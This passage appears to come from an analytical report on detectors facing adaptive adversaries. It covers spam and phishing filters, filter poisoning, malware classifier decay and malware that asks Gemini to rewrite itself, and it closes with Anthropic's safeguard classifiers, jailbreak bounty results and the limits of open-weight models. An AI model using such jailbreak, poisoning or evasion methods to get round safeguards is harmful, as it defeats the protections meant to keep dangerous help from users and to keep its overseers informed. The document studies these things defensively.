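Afane and colleagues instructed the model to remove urgent language, deadlines and sums of money. A person following the same instructions might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test that. They also didn't test whether people would fall for the rewritten emails, so we don't know how much effectiveness, if any, the emails lost by evading detection.

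*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human writers. A German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails, which included both human and AI writing. People already evaded this filter almost every time, so AI could hardly have done better.

The researchers then set the filter to let everything through and sent emails to about 7,700 staff. Of those who received a generic email, 3.7% clicked when AI had written it and 4.1% when a person had. When AI personalised each email using information from the web, 10.0% clicked. When a researcher personalised the emails by hand, 24.2% clicked, but the researcher could write only about nine an hour.

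The AI emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The human-written ones would cost nearly $10 per click at a wage of $20 an hour. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Personal details seem to matter more than fluent writing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing AI-written emails with real ones.

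There is good evidence that AI makes phishing cheaper, but much less that AI-written text is inherently harder to filter. Cheaper messages are a problem even if each is as easy to catch as before. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues point out that filtering pushes spammers to send ever more messages to maintain their profits. If a filter improves from catching 90% of spam to catching 99%, a spammer can reach as many inboxes as before by sending ten times as many messages.

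Old tricks also still work on some new filters. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) summarises Barracuda's finding that over a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text got past both traditional and AI-based filters. The hidden text is essentially the padding that Fawcett described 23 years earlier.

Defenders can use AI too. In the study that estimated the profits from automated phishing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly, with no false positives. That is encouraging, but a sample this small can't rule out a false positive rate of nearly 1%, which would make a large company lose a lot of legitimate mail. Afane and colleagues also found that adding AI-rewritten phishing to the training data improved three simple classifiers' accuracy on such emails by 10% to 13%. The added emails and the test emails were rewritten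 in the same way, so the gain would probably be smaller against a spammer who used a different method.

### What a bank learns, and when

Someone who finds spam in their inbox can report it immediately, but fraud on a payment card may go unnoticed until the customer checks a statement. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a real system. Within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, 1% of compromised cards were blocked, rising to 30% within a day and the large majority within a week to ten days.

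Investigators can determine sooner whether some payments are fraudulent, but they can check only a few of those the model flags. Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore proposed learning from both the investigators' recent feedback and older payments whose status has since become clear, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains.

Suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Investigators check the 100 most suspicious and find 40 frauds. Their feedback arrives quickly, but the sample is unrepresentative, with 40% fraud instead of 0.2%. It is also tiny compared with the million payments from ten days, so it would barely affect a single model trained on everything. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that trains one classifier on the feedback and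 another on labels that arrive later, then combines their scores. The feedback classifier helps the system respond to recent changes.

A bank's fraud classifier can't learn quickly about a new kind of fraud that it labels harmless. Investigators never see these cases, because they check only what the classifier flags. The bank finds out when customers complain, and until then the fraudsters can repeat whatever worked.

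The model's decisions also affect which transactions the bank can later identify as fraudulent or legitimate. If the model blocks all large gift card purchases made after midnight, there are no completed purchases for customers to dispute. Unless the bank contacts customers to check, it won't learn how many of the blocked purchases were legitimate, or notice if fraudsters have stopped attempting them and the rule now blocks only honest people.

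*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are merely delayed from labels that are missing for reasons related to the model's decision or to whether a payment is fraudulent. Delay alone makes the bank's estimate of its model's accuracy out of date, but the second kind of missing label biases the estimate, and waiting won't fix that.

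A bank can estimate how many of its blocked payments are fraudulent by checking a random sample of them. If it blocks 1,000 payments a day and lets a random 1% of them through, it will have 300 outcomes after a month. If 80% of those turn out to be fraudulent, the true share among all blocked payments is probably between 75% and 85%. With an average payment of $200, this would cost the bank about $1,600 a day in fraud. Phoning a random sample of the affected customers instead would avoid most of that loss.

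Random checks are much less useful for estimating how much fraud the model misses, because fraud is rare among the payments it passes. If investigators check 1,000 of the 99,900 unflagged payments and find one fraud, the best estimate is that the model missed 100, but the true number could plausibly be from 3 to more than 500.

Another option is to reassess a payment using later payments on the same card. More than 90% of compromised cards have at least one more payment within a day of the first fraud, well before most of the labels arrive. A payment that looked normal at noon may look suspicious by evening if three similar ones have followed it.

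*A Temporal Algebraic Framework* cites tests by Parreira and Prati on eleven datasets, in which measured performance fell as labels took longer to arrive. It is harder to establish from public evidence how quickly a frozen fraud model decays, because banks rarely share their data. In 2003, Fawcett knew of no public dataset that contained genuine fraudulent transactions.

### The case against constant learning

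Retraining a fraud model as often as possible isn't always best when the newest labels are the least reliable. Suppose a bank retrains every night on the previous day's payments. At the delays measured above, about 70% of the newly compromised cards wouldn't have been blocked yet, so their fraudulent payments would go into the training data as legitimate. Waiting ten days would fix most of these errors, but a type of fraud that grows by 20% a day would be six times as common by then.

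Learning can also fail to update the part of the filter that needs to change. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that machine learning had degenerated into the cat-and-mouse game it was supposed to end. He proposed letting the filter learn how to split a message into pieces, as well as how to score them. A filter that always splits words at dots will break "v.ia.g.ra" into four harmless fragments, and it won't recognize the word even if it learns new scores for the fragments every night.

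The most serious objection is that an adversary can corrupt the detector by poisoning its training data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless.

The attack can work even if every label is correct. Suppose a filter is trained on 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails. The word "meeting" is in 100 of the legitimate emails and 10 of the spam emails, so it counts strongly in a message's favour. The attacker then sends 100 emails that each contain a whole dictionary, and the user rightly marks them as spam. Now "meeting" is in 110 of 5,100 spam emails, or 2.2%, compared with 2% of legitimate emails, so it no longer counts in a message's favour. A rarer word that had appeared in five legitimate emails and no spam is now about 20 times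 as common in spam as in legitimate email. The filter starts blocking legitimate mail, and the user may well turn it off.

Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated a focused version that stops the victim from receiving a particular email. For example, a company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam full of the words it expects in a rival's bid.

They proposed two defences. One tests how each new message would affect the filter's accuracy and leaves out any that would lower it significantly. This works well against the dictionary attack, since each of its emails affects thousands of words, but an email aimed at one future message may hardly change the overall accuracy. The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds to the data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so a higher threshold may still separate the two.

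These were experiments by researchers, not attacks on a live service. But spammers who pad their messages with ordinary words to get past a filter may unintentionally poison it slightly if users then report those messages. Something similar happened in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, where retraining turned innocent words into signs of spam.

A frozen filter can't be poisoned, but it will miss new kinds of spam, as the old SpamAssassin releases did. Operators can reduce the risk of poisoning while still updating the filter, for instance by limiting how much any one sender or user contributes to the training data, and by comparing each retrained filter with the previous version on a fixed set of trusted messages before deploying it.

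### Telling the causes apart

Much of the change in spam has nothing to do with filters. Fawcett found that some topics, such as pornography and mortgages, were always present, while others came and went. The word "christmas" surged at the end of 2002. In April 2003, spammers sent a flood of advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, which soon died down.

Guerra and colleagues cite Sullivan, who analyzed 2,500 spam messages and concluded that spam evolves slowly and that its volatility is a myth. In his data, features that stayed the same over time accounted for 70% of the variation between messages, and features that changed for 16%. The sample was small, but it suggests that a filter can face a constant stream of new wording while most of what identifies spam stays the same.

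*Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) notes that both customers and fraudsters change their behaviour. A bank can look for seasonal effects by comparing this December with last December, and by checking whether legitimate payments have changed in the same way as fraudulent ones. If both have moved towards online toy shops, Christmas is a better explanation than evasion. If only fraudulent payments have moved to just below the amount that triggers a check, evasion is much more likely.

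Comparing customers protected by different filters can mislead, because spammers send the same templates to everyone. If one provider's filter leads spammers to abandon a trick, the trick may disappear from other providers' mail too. The Swedish chlamydia variant posed the same problem, since it also spread to counties whose tests could detect it.

It would be better to randomise the rules. Suppose a provider writes 100 new rules, each for a different trick, then puts a random 50 into use and holds back the rest for six months. It tracks all 100 tricks in spam traps, mailboxes that exist only to collect spam, so that it also counts messages the filter would have missed. If the tricks with active rules fall from 5% of spam to 1%, and the others fall from 5% to 3%, the new rules caused about half of the first group's decline. The rest would have happened anyway, because of changing fashions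 among spammers or other companies' filters.

This experiment would require the provider to deliver some spam it knew how to block. It would also work only if spammers dropped tricks one at a time. If they replaced whole templates instead, tricks without active rules would disappear along with the others, and the experiment would underestimate the filter's effect.

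## The record of malware detectors

A spam message only has to persuade someone, but a malicious program also has to run on the victim's computer and do its job. This limits how its author can disguise it, and some detectors exploit the limit better than others.

The simplest way to detect malware is to search files for a signature, a pattern copied from a known malicious file. Signatures rarely flag harmless files, but they rely on a file's exact contents, which a malware author can often change without affecting what the program does.

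A static learned model compares many properties of a file with those of earlier files. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained one on 2,568 numbers per file, which describe properties such as its size, its text, how random its bytes look and whether a publisher has signed it. Changing a few bytes hardly affects most of these numbers. But these properties are only correlated with malicious behavior, so a malware author may be able to change them without breaking the program.

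A behavioural detector monitors what a program does when it runs, including which other programs it starts, which computers it contacts, and when. A program that steals documents has to open them and send them somewhere, so behaviour should be the hardest of the three to change. Commercial products usually combine methods. The roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal use signatures, rules of thumb and machine learning.

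### Testing in time order

By 2018, researchers had published Android malware classifiers with F₁ scores as high as 0.99 out of a possible 1. F₁ is the harmonic mean of the share of malware caught and the share of alerts that are correct. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) showed that such high scores depended heavily on how researchers ran the tests.

The usual test, ten-fold cross-validation, trains the classifier on a random nine tenths of the files and tests it on the rest, repeating this until every file has been tested. If the files span three years, the classifier is trained on malware from 2016 before it is tested on malware from 2014. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the classifier has usually been trained on relatives of the files it is tested on. When a new family appears in real use, the detector has not been trained on any of its members.

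Pendlebury and colleagues tested two published classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. DREBIN, which uses simple static features, scored 0.91 when apps from all years were shuffled between the training and test sets, but 0.58 when it was trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android's functions, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Part of the drop may be due to less training data, since the 2014 training set had only about half as many apps as the shuffled one.

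They found two other ways that data can inflate a score. The first is containing too much malware. MaMaDroid's best published result came from data that was 86% malware, although most estimates put malware at 6% to 19% of Android apps. The second is containing malware that is older than the harmless apps, because a classifier can then do well by learning to tell old apps from new ones.

To measure decay, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed "area under time", or AUT. The tester calculates a score such as F₁ for each of N months, averages each pair of neighbouring months, and then averages those averages:

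AUT = [1/(N−1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2

Here f(k) is the score in month k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N−1. A classifier that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 over three months has pair averages of 0.8 and 0.6, so its AUT is 0.7. A classifier that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT, so AUT doesn't show when a detector fails. A deep-learning classifier had a higher AUT than DREBIN over the two years, 0.64 against 0.58, but DREBIN was better for the first few months, so an operator who retrains every quarter might reasonably prefer it.

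### Results on recent malware

Joyce and colleagues collected 3.2 million files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the next 12. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malicious ones, so a frozen static model can apparently still detect most malware over the three months after training.

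That result is a bit optimistic, because Joyce and colleagues discarded files they couldn't clearly label, which were probably among the hardest to classify. A 1% false positive rate is also too high for many uses, because malicious files are rare.

A malware classifier did much worse than in its ordinary test on a set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each file when it was scanned again a month or more later. When the classifier compared a random malicious file with a random harmless one, it wrongly gave the harmless file the higher score for 0.3% of pairs in the ordinary test, but for 4.6% when the malicious file came from this set.

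Newness can't be the main reason these files were hard for the classifier. Many of them dated from the same weeks as the training data, and the classifier did fairly well on 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from that data. It scored 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the files that antivirus products had missed, on a measure that averages the share of correct alerts over all thresholds. These results don't prove that anyone designed the missed files to evade detection, because picking the files that 70 products missed would select hard cases even if nobody had tried to make them hard.

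Over longer periods, studies differ widely on how much worse a detector performs if it is never updated. In Saul and colleagues' experiment, the fixed classifier was only about two percentage points worse than the updated one over a year. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 30 points on Windows files from 2017 and 2018. At a 1% false positive rate, a model that was never updated caught an average of 56.6% of malware, while one retrained every month on fully labelled data caught 86.7%.

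They trained their frozen model on a single month of files, which probably explains much of the difference. They also combined two collections that had sampled files differently, so some of the apparent change came from the sampling. *LAMDA* (2025) should allow longer comparisons on Android, since it covers over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015.

### What the remedies cost

Retraining requires new, correctly labelled files. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), labelling new malware means either having an expert take it apart or running it for a long time in a sealed environment, and neither scales. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day by hand.

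They compared several remedies on the 71,988 apps from 2015 and 2016. The table gives the results for DREBIN, with working days calculated at 80 apps a day.

| Remedy | Apps for experts to examine | Working days | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Label the 1% it is least sure of each month | 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| Decline to judge doubtful apps | 10,283 | 129 | 0.72 |
| Label the 10% it is least sure of each month | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 |
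| Label everything and retrain monthly | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 |

The first few labels help the most. Nine days of labeling provide more than half of the improvement that 900 days would, and 900 working days would not fit into two years without more staff. Monthly retraining on everything still falls short of the 0.91 from the shuffled test, partly because new malware appears between updates. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, also warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

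A system called Transcend and its successor, Transcendent, decline to judge files that look unusual for the class a classifier has assigned them to. They compare each new file with earlier files of that class. For example, if the classifier calls an app harmless but only two in a hundred known harmless apps look as odd, the system quarantines the app until an expert can examine it. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) tested Transcendent on malware spanning five years.

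Quarantine works only if the classifier's mistakes look unusual. When Pendlebury and colleagues added it to MaMaDroid, the detector quarantined 3,595 apps and its AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28, presumably because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence. After they retrained MaMaDroid on a higher proportion of malware, quarantine raised its AUT from 0.53 to 0.68, but the detector quarantined 24,390 apps, a third of the total. Quarantine is also a poor defence against mimicry, because a malicious file that closely resembles harmless software won't look unusual.

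Operators can combine quarantining files with labelling them. *DRMD* (2025) points out that the methods for choosing which files to quarantine are similar to those for choosing which to label. When an expert examines a quarantined file, their verdict is also a label for the next round of training.

F₁ combines misses and false alarms, so AUT can improve even when false alarms rise sharply. For example, Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN on data that was 25% malware instead of 10%, without collecting any new labels. Its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.62 because the number of malicious apps it missed fell from 3,851 to 2,815, even though the number of harmless apps it wrongly flagged more than doubled, from 965 to 2,156.

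Minnei and colleagues avoided this problem by holding false positives at 1% throughout. These are their results on the Windows files:

| Monthly update | Share labelled by experts | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56.6% |
| Model labels the 10% it is surest of | 0% | 52.1% |
| Random files | 1% | 67.0% |
| Best method of choosing files | 1% | 69.0% |
| Random files | 10% | 79.0% |
| Best method of choosing files | 10% | 85.5% |
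| Every file | 100% | 86.7% |

When only 1% of the files were labelled, choosing them carefully made little difference, and one method did slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. At 10%, the best method did almost as well as labelling every file. But 10% of this collection is nearly 150,000 files, which would take more than seven years to label at 80 per working day. Researchers avoid this work by using the verdicts of antivirus products as labels, which means waiting for those products to catch up.

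Letting the model label files itself made it worse, because its mistakes went into the training data as correct labels. The same would happen to a spam filter retrained on its own classifications. *ADAPT* (2025) reports significant improvements from another method of self-labelling, but says that expert labels may eventually become necessary. Minnei and colleagues also found that self-labelling helped when experts had first labelled 1% or 2% of the files.

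These remedies address change in general, not deliberate evasion. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* notes that none of the updating methods it discusses accounts for an attacker who is trying to fool the model, and retraining also gives such an attacker a chance to poison the training data.

### How much of the decay is adaptation

DREBIN's decay, like that of Saul and colleagues' frozen classifier, could reflect adaptation to similar detectors in use at the time, or changes unrelated to detection. Harmless apps change too, for instance when Android adds new functions.

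Minnei and colleagues tried to measure the change directly. For each feature, they checked whether it pointed towards the same class, malicious or harmless, in the next month's files as in the training data. The detector did better when more features kept pointing the same way, with a correlation of 0.72 on Windows and 0.58 on Android. This measure can warn that a detector's features are becoming less reliable, but it can't identify who or what caused the change.

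In Locked Shields, a large cyber defence exercise held every year in Tallinn, one team breaks into a network and another tries to find the infected machines and cut them off. Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, trained classifiers on the network traffic from one year's exercise and tested them on another's.

| Trained on | Tested on | Malicious traffic missed | Harmless traffic flagged |
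|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 0.9% | 3% |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 2018 | 2018 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2018 | 2017 | 0.9% | 5% |

The classifiers did worse on traffic from the other year, but the pattern doesn't fit evasion. The 2017 classifier missed less of the attackers' traffic in 2018, when it should have missed more if they had learned to hide from it. It also flagged twice as much harmless traffic. The 2018 classifier did worse on traffic from 2017, which attackers had produced before they could adapt to that classifier. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had too little information about how the teams' methods had changed, and write that they can't definitely attribute the differences to co-evolution. Changes in the harmless traffic seem to explain much of the decline.

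Real attackers also use less sophisticated methods than much of the research assumes. Academic work on evasion often gives the attacker access to a model's gradients, which show how its score would respond to a small change in each feature. Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, investigated whether real attackers use gradients and, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), couldn't identify any who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that the group considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

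This is weak evidence that no attacker uses gradients, because calculating them needn't leave a trace in the finished file. But if most attackers make crude changes and keep whatever gets through, malware adapts more like a weed than like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game, who knows all the filter's scores. Crude changes may also be more effective against file scanners than against the network detectors that both of these papers discuss, because malware authors can test a file on VirusTotal, while outsiders can't easily test traffic against a company's private network detector.

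Attackers who deliberately adapt to a classifier could do a lot of damage. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained a program to alter malicious traffic until a frozen classifier passed it. It succeeded about 15% of the time when it could change each feature by a hundredth of that feature's standard deviation, and 97% of the time when it could change each by a tenth. In a related experiment that limited attackers to small changes, retraining the classifier once on the altered traffic made most further attacks fail. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues don't expect that fix to last, because they think real attackers can make much larger changes with almost no downside. However, their program altered numbers that describe traffic, not the traffic itself, so it didn't have to keep the attack working.

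### Malware that rewrites itself

In all these cases, a person had to write each new version of the malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes early attempts to have a language model write the new versions.

The clearest example is PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025. It was designed to ask Google's Gemini model for new code that antivirus software wouldn't recognise. In one version, Gemini was supposed to rewrite the entire source code every hour, including the instructions for the next rewrite. The program also tried to copy itself to removable drives. If the rewriting and copying had worked, and antivirus products had deleted some copies and missed others, PROMPTFLUX would have met Lewontin's conditions for natural selection without anyone choosing the changes.

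The malware's developer had disabled the self-updating function in one version, and Google concluded that the program couldn't yet compromise a victim's computer. The program also depended on access to Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected to the malware.

A Russian government-backed group used the malware PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine to collect documents and information about computers. PROMPTSTEAL didn't rewrite itself, but it queried a language model for the commands it needed instead of carrying them in its own code. Google says this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations.

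A follow-up, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes HONESTCUE, malware that gets part of its code from Gemini while running. A static detector can't examine that code because it isn't in the file. Google thinks HONESTCUE was probably still a proof of concept. A single VirusTotal account had submitted many slightly different samples, possibly to see which ones antivirus products caught, so a person still seems to have been selecting the variants. Google found that such experiments had not fundamentally changed the threat by the end of 2025, but language models have improved a great deal since then, so this finding is a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

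Automatic rewriting is a serious problem for signatures, since a signature for one version may not match the next. It is less of a problem for behavioural detectors, because a rewritten program still has to steal the same documents. Behavioural detectors can also look for regular requests to an AI service.

### Can a program hide its timing?

Some researchers hope that certain behaviours are impossible to hide. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) argues that timing is one of them. Ordinary activity on a computer comes in bursts separated by long pauses, while malware pursuing a goal tends to act at more regular intervals, so a detector can flag programs that are too regular. Luo writes that malware can't "evolve past" this test because regularity is a property of goal-directed behaviour itself.

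Luo's own experiments refute this. He built both the malware and the detector, and ran them on isolated machines. When he made the malware's timing more irregular but kept its average pace the same, it passed the timing test and still got as much done. Elsewhere in the report, he accepts that the strong form of the trade-off between stealth and function is "falsified". Only malware with a tight deadline might still have to act regularly.

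Luo also ran several rounds of selection. Against ordinary signatures and rules, every variant survived without triggering an alert, so no variant had an advantage. When his behavioural detector began killing the malware it found, all nine variants died. In a later round with eight new variants, one survived all three of its ten-minute runs, completed its tasks and evaded six patrols by the detector.

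Luo overstates the result when he says that blind selection had independently found the escape routes his theory predicted. The eight variants came from a planned grid, and the survivor was the one that combined the two main changes his theory pointed to, so the round tested his prediction but didn't show evolution discovering anything. Three runs are also very few, since a variant that survived only half the time would survive all three one time in eight.

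Luo's fallback position is more plausible. Malware that passed the timing test still behaved slightly unusually. The detector flagged about 9% of events while this malware was active, compared with 2.7% during ordinary activity, and counting the flagged events over a longer period revealed the malware. To escape both tests, malware would have to vary its timing and also either use ordinary-looking commands or act less often. Luo acknowledges that either of these would weaken the count. So malware seems able to evolve to hide its timing, but hiding everything else as well may slow it down.

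The detector's false alarms are a bigger practical problem than Luo's summary suggests. He reports that it catches 93% of the malware's activity with a false positive rate of 3.84% on newly added machines. But when he tested what each part of the detector contributed, the complete version flagged 24.7% of harmless events. A version that used only timing flagged 9.3% of them and still caught 89.7% of the malware's activity.

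Behavioural detectors can also become less accurate over time. Luo trained a version on one day of harmless activity from a public dataset of office computers, then froze it. It flagged no harmless events from the same period, but flagged between 5% and 24% of them about a week later. Luo attributes this to drift and says the rate was highest on the most distant day, but his table shows about 24% after seven days and 5% after nine. The cause may instead have been an unusual day that a single day of training hadn't prepared the detector for.

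## AI safeguards in use

Companies that run language models need to avoid false alarms as much as antivirus companies do, because nearly all their users want something harmless. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks that get around this training. Some companies therefore add classifiers that screen users' messages and the model's replies.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of its classifiers. These accounts include failures and drawbacks, but the company chose what to test and what to publish.

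### Classifiers trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its safeguard classifiers. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows high-school chemistry but not advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example prompts and answers for each category. These examples are translated and reworded, and some are recast in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train the classifiers on the results and on harmless examples from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can add it to the list and generate more training data without waiting for real attacks.

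One classifier checks the prompt. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every word or part of a word whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions, even counting answers with only half the detail an unguarded model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but only because a software error let the system keep sending text after the classifier had flagged it. Better recognition wouldn't have fixed that error, just as recognizing blackgrass more reliably wouldn't help a farmer whose blackgrass is resistant to herbicide.

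The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a more lenient version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, not on this version with the low refusal rate.

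### A week against a frozen classifier

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a Claude model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It deliberately left the classifiers unchanged for the week. The 339 participants who got at least one answer spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

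Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. People who start at the same time and need that long will finish at about the same time, even if none of them learns from the others. This is a simpler explanation than a population evolving past a fixed detector.

The challenge was easier than real misuse in one way, because participants got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out, but would also have more time than the one week participants had.

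### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that checking prompts and answers separately left gaps that attackers could exploit. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This made the system harder to jailbreak but 50% more expensive to run.

The safeguard runs in two stages to save compute. A classifier that needs little compute screens everything, and a more accurate one checks only what the first flags. The first stage can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

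In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it calculates a large set of internal numbers at each step. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. The model already calculates these numbers to write, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

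In the table, a failure is serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious failures | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
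| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system has the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on only one failure in 198,000 queries. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 failures on average in that many queries, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is stronger, because the three newer systems together had eight failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 18.6 expected at the oldest system's rate. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the test questions, the rewards and the guarded model varied across the tests.

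Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the two-stage systems. Expert testers outside the programme found some for the version without a probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much compute as running Claude Opus 4. The same post says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 87% figure exaggerates the benefit of the new design, since the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the researchers' own comparison. But the 0.05% covers every request the system flagged in a month of real traffic, including any that were dangerous, so the rate of false refusals may be lower.

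Jailbreaks that evade classifiers also make a model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of questions correctly on a hard science test, but only 49% and 32% under two jailbreaks that could get past the older classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this drop, because the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

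### Retraining after a few failures

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers retrain their classifiers as soon as an attack succeeds, instead of continuing to look for a defence that resists every attack. It points out that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release.

Researchers tested the idea on six kinds of jailbreak. Each defence learned from as little as one successful example of each kind, plus up to 1,000 variations written by a language model. The best method, retraining an existing classifier, cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of modified attacks by more than 15. Without the variations, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with 1.3% when the classifier had all of them.

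In another method, a language model wrote text patterns to search for, much like malware signatures. These also blocked most similar attacks but were noticeably worse against modified ones.

Anthropic later tried retraining, using about 16,000 prompts from its own human testing. It sorted the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half.

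| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Later attacks that succeeded | 11% | 0.53% |
| False positives on advanced biology questions | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| Time to build | None | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Time to evaluate | None | 1 to 2 hours |
| Time to put into use | None | Sometimes days |

Splitting the attacks by time makes the test more realistic than splitting them at random, as it does for malware. But the people who wrote the later attacks weren't facing the retrained classifier, so the 0.53% measures how well retraining worked before attackers could adapt to it.

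The biology results show that a low average refusal rate can be misleading, because a classifier that blocks one request in 2,000 overall may still block a large share of a biologist's questions. Anthropic therefore exempts some vetted users from the classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company.

Some failures require more than retraining. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that after government testers found a universal jailbreak, the company redesigned part of its system instead of just blocking that attack. The company expects simple fixes to take 1 to 10 days and new kinds of defence to take weeks or months.

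In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days. In February 2026, it reported that it had not learned of any public ones since. It also said that fixing the jailbreaks it had found privately took longer than it had hoped.

The absence of public jailbreaks is some evidence that they are hard to find, but not proof. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for one, so people who find them have reason not to post them. The classifiers also block only a narrow range of topics, so most people who enjoy jailbreaking chatbots don't need to get past them. In the odds model, a detector that reaches only a small part of the population creates little pressure to evade it.

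### Models that nobody can recall

Retraining helps only while the developer controls the model. Some companies release a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, so that anyone can download and run it. They can publish a safer version later, but they can't update or recall the copies people already have.

Separate classifiers offer little protection once a model has been downloaded, because whoever runs the copy can leave them out. The developer can train the model itself to refuse, but can't update that training in copies already downloaded, and a user can retrain the model to remove it. An attacker can also test a downloaded copy indefinitely without anyone logging the attempts or closing his account.

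Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it, but this protection may not last. Anthropic has removed some such material, and it warns that a sophisticated attacker who had the weights could plausibly undo the effect by training the model further. Anthropic doesn't release its weights, but it lists theft as one way someone could obtain a Claude model without its classifiers.

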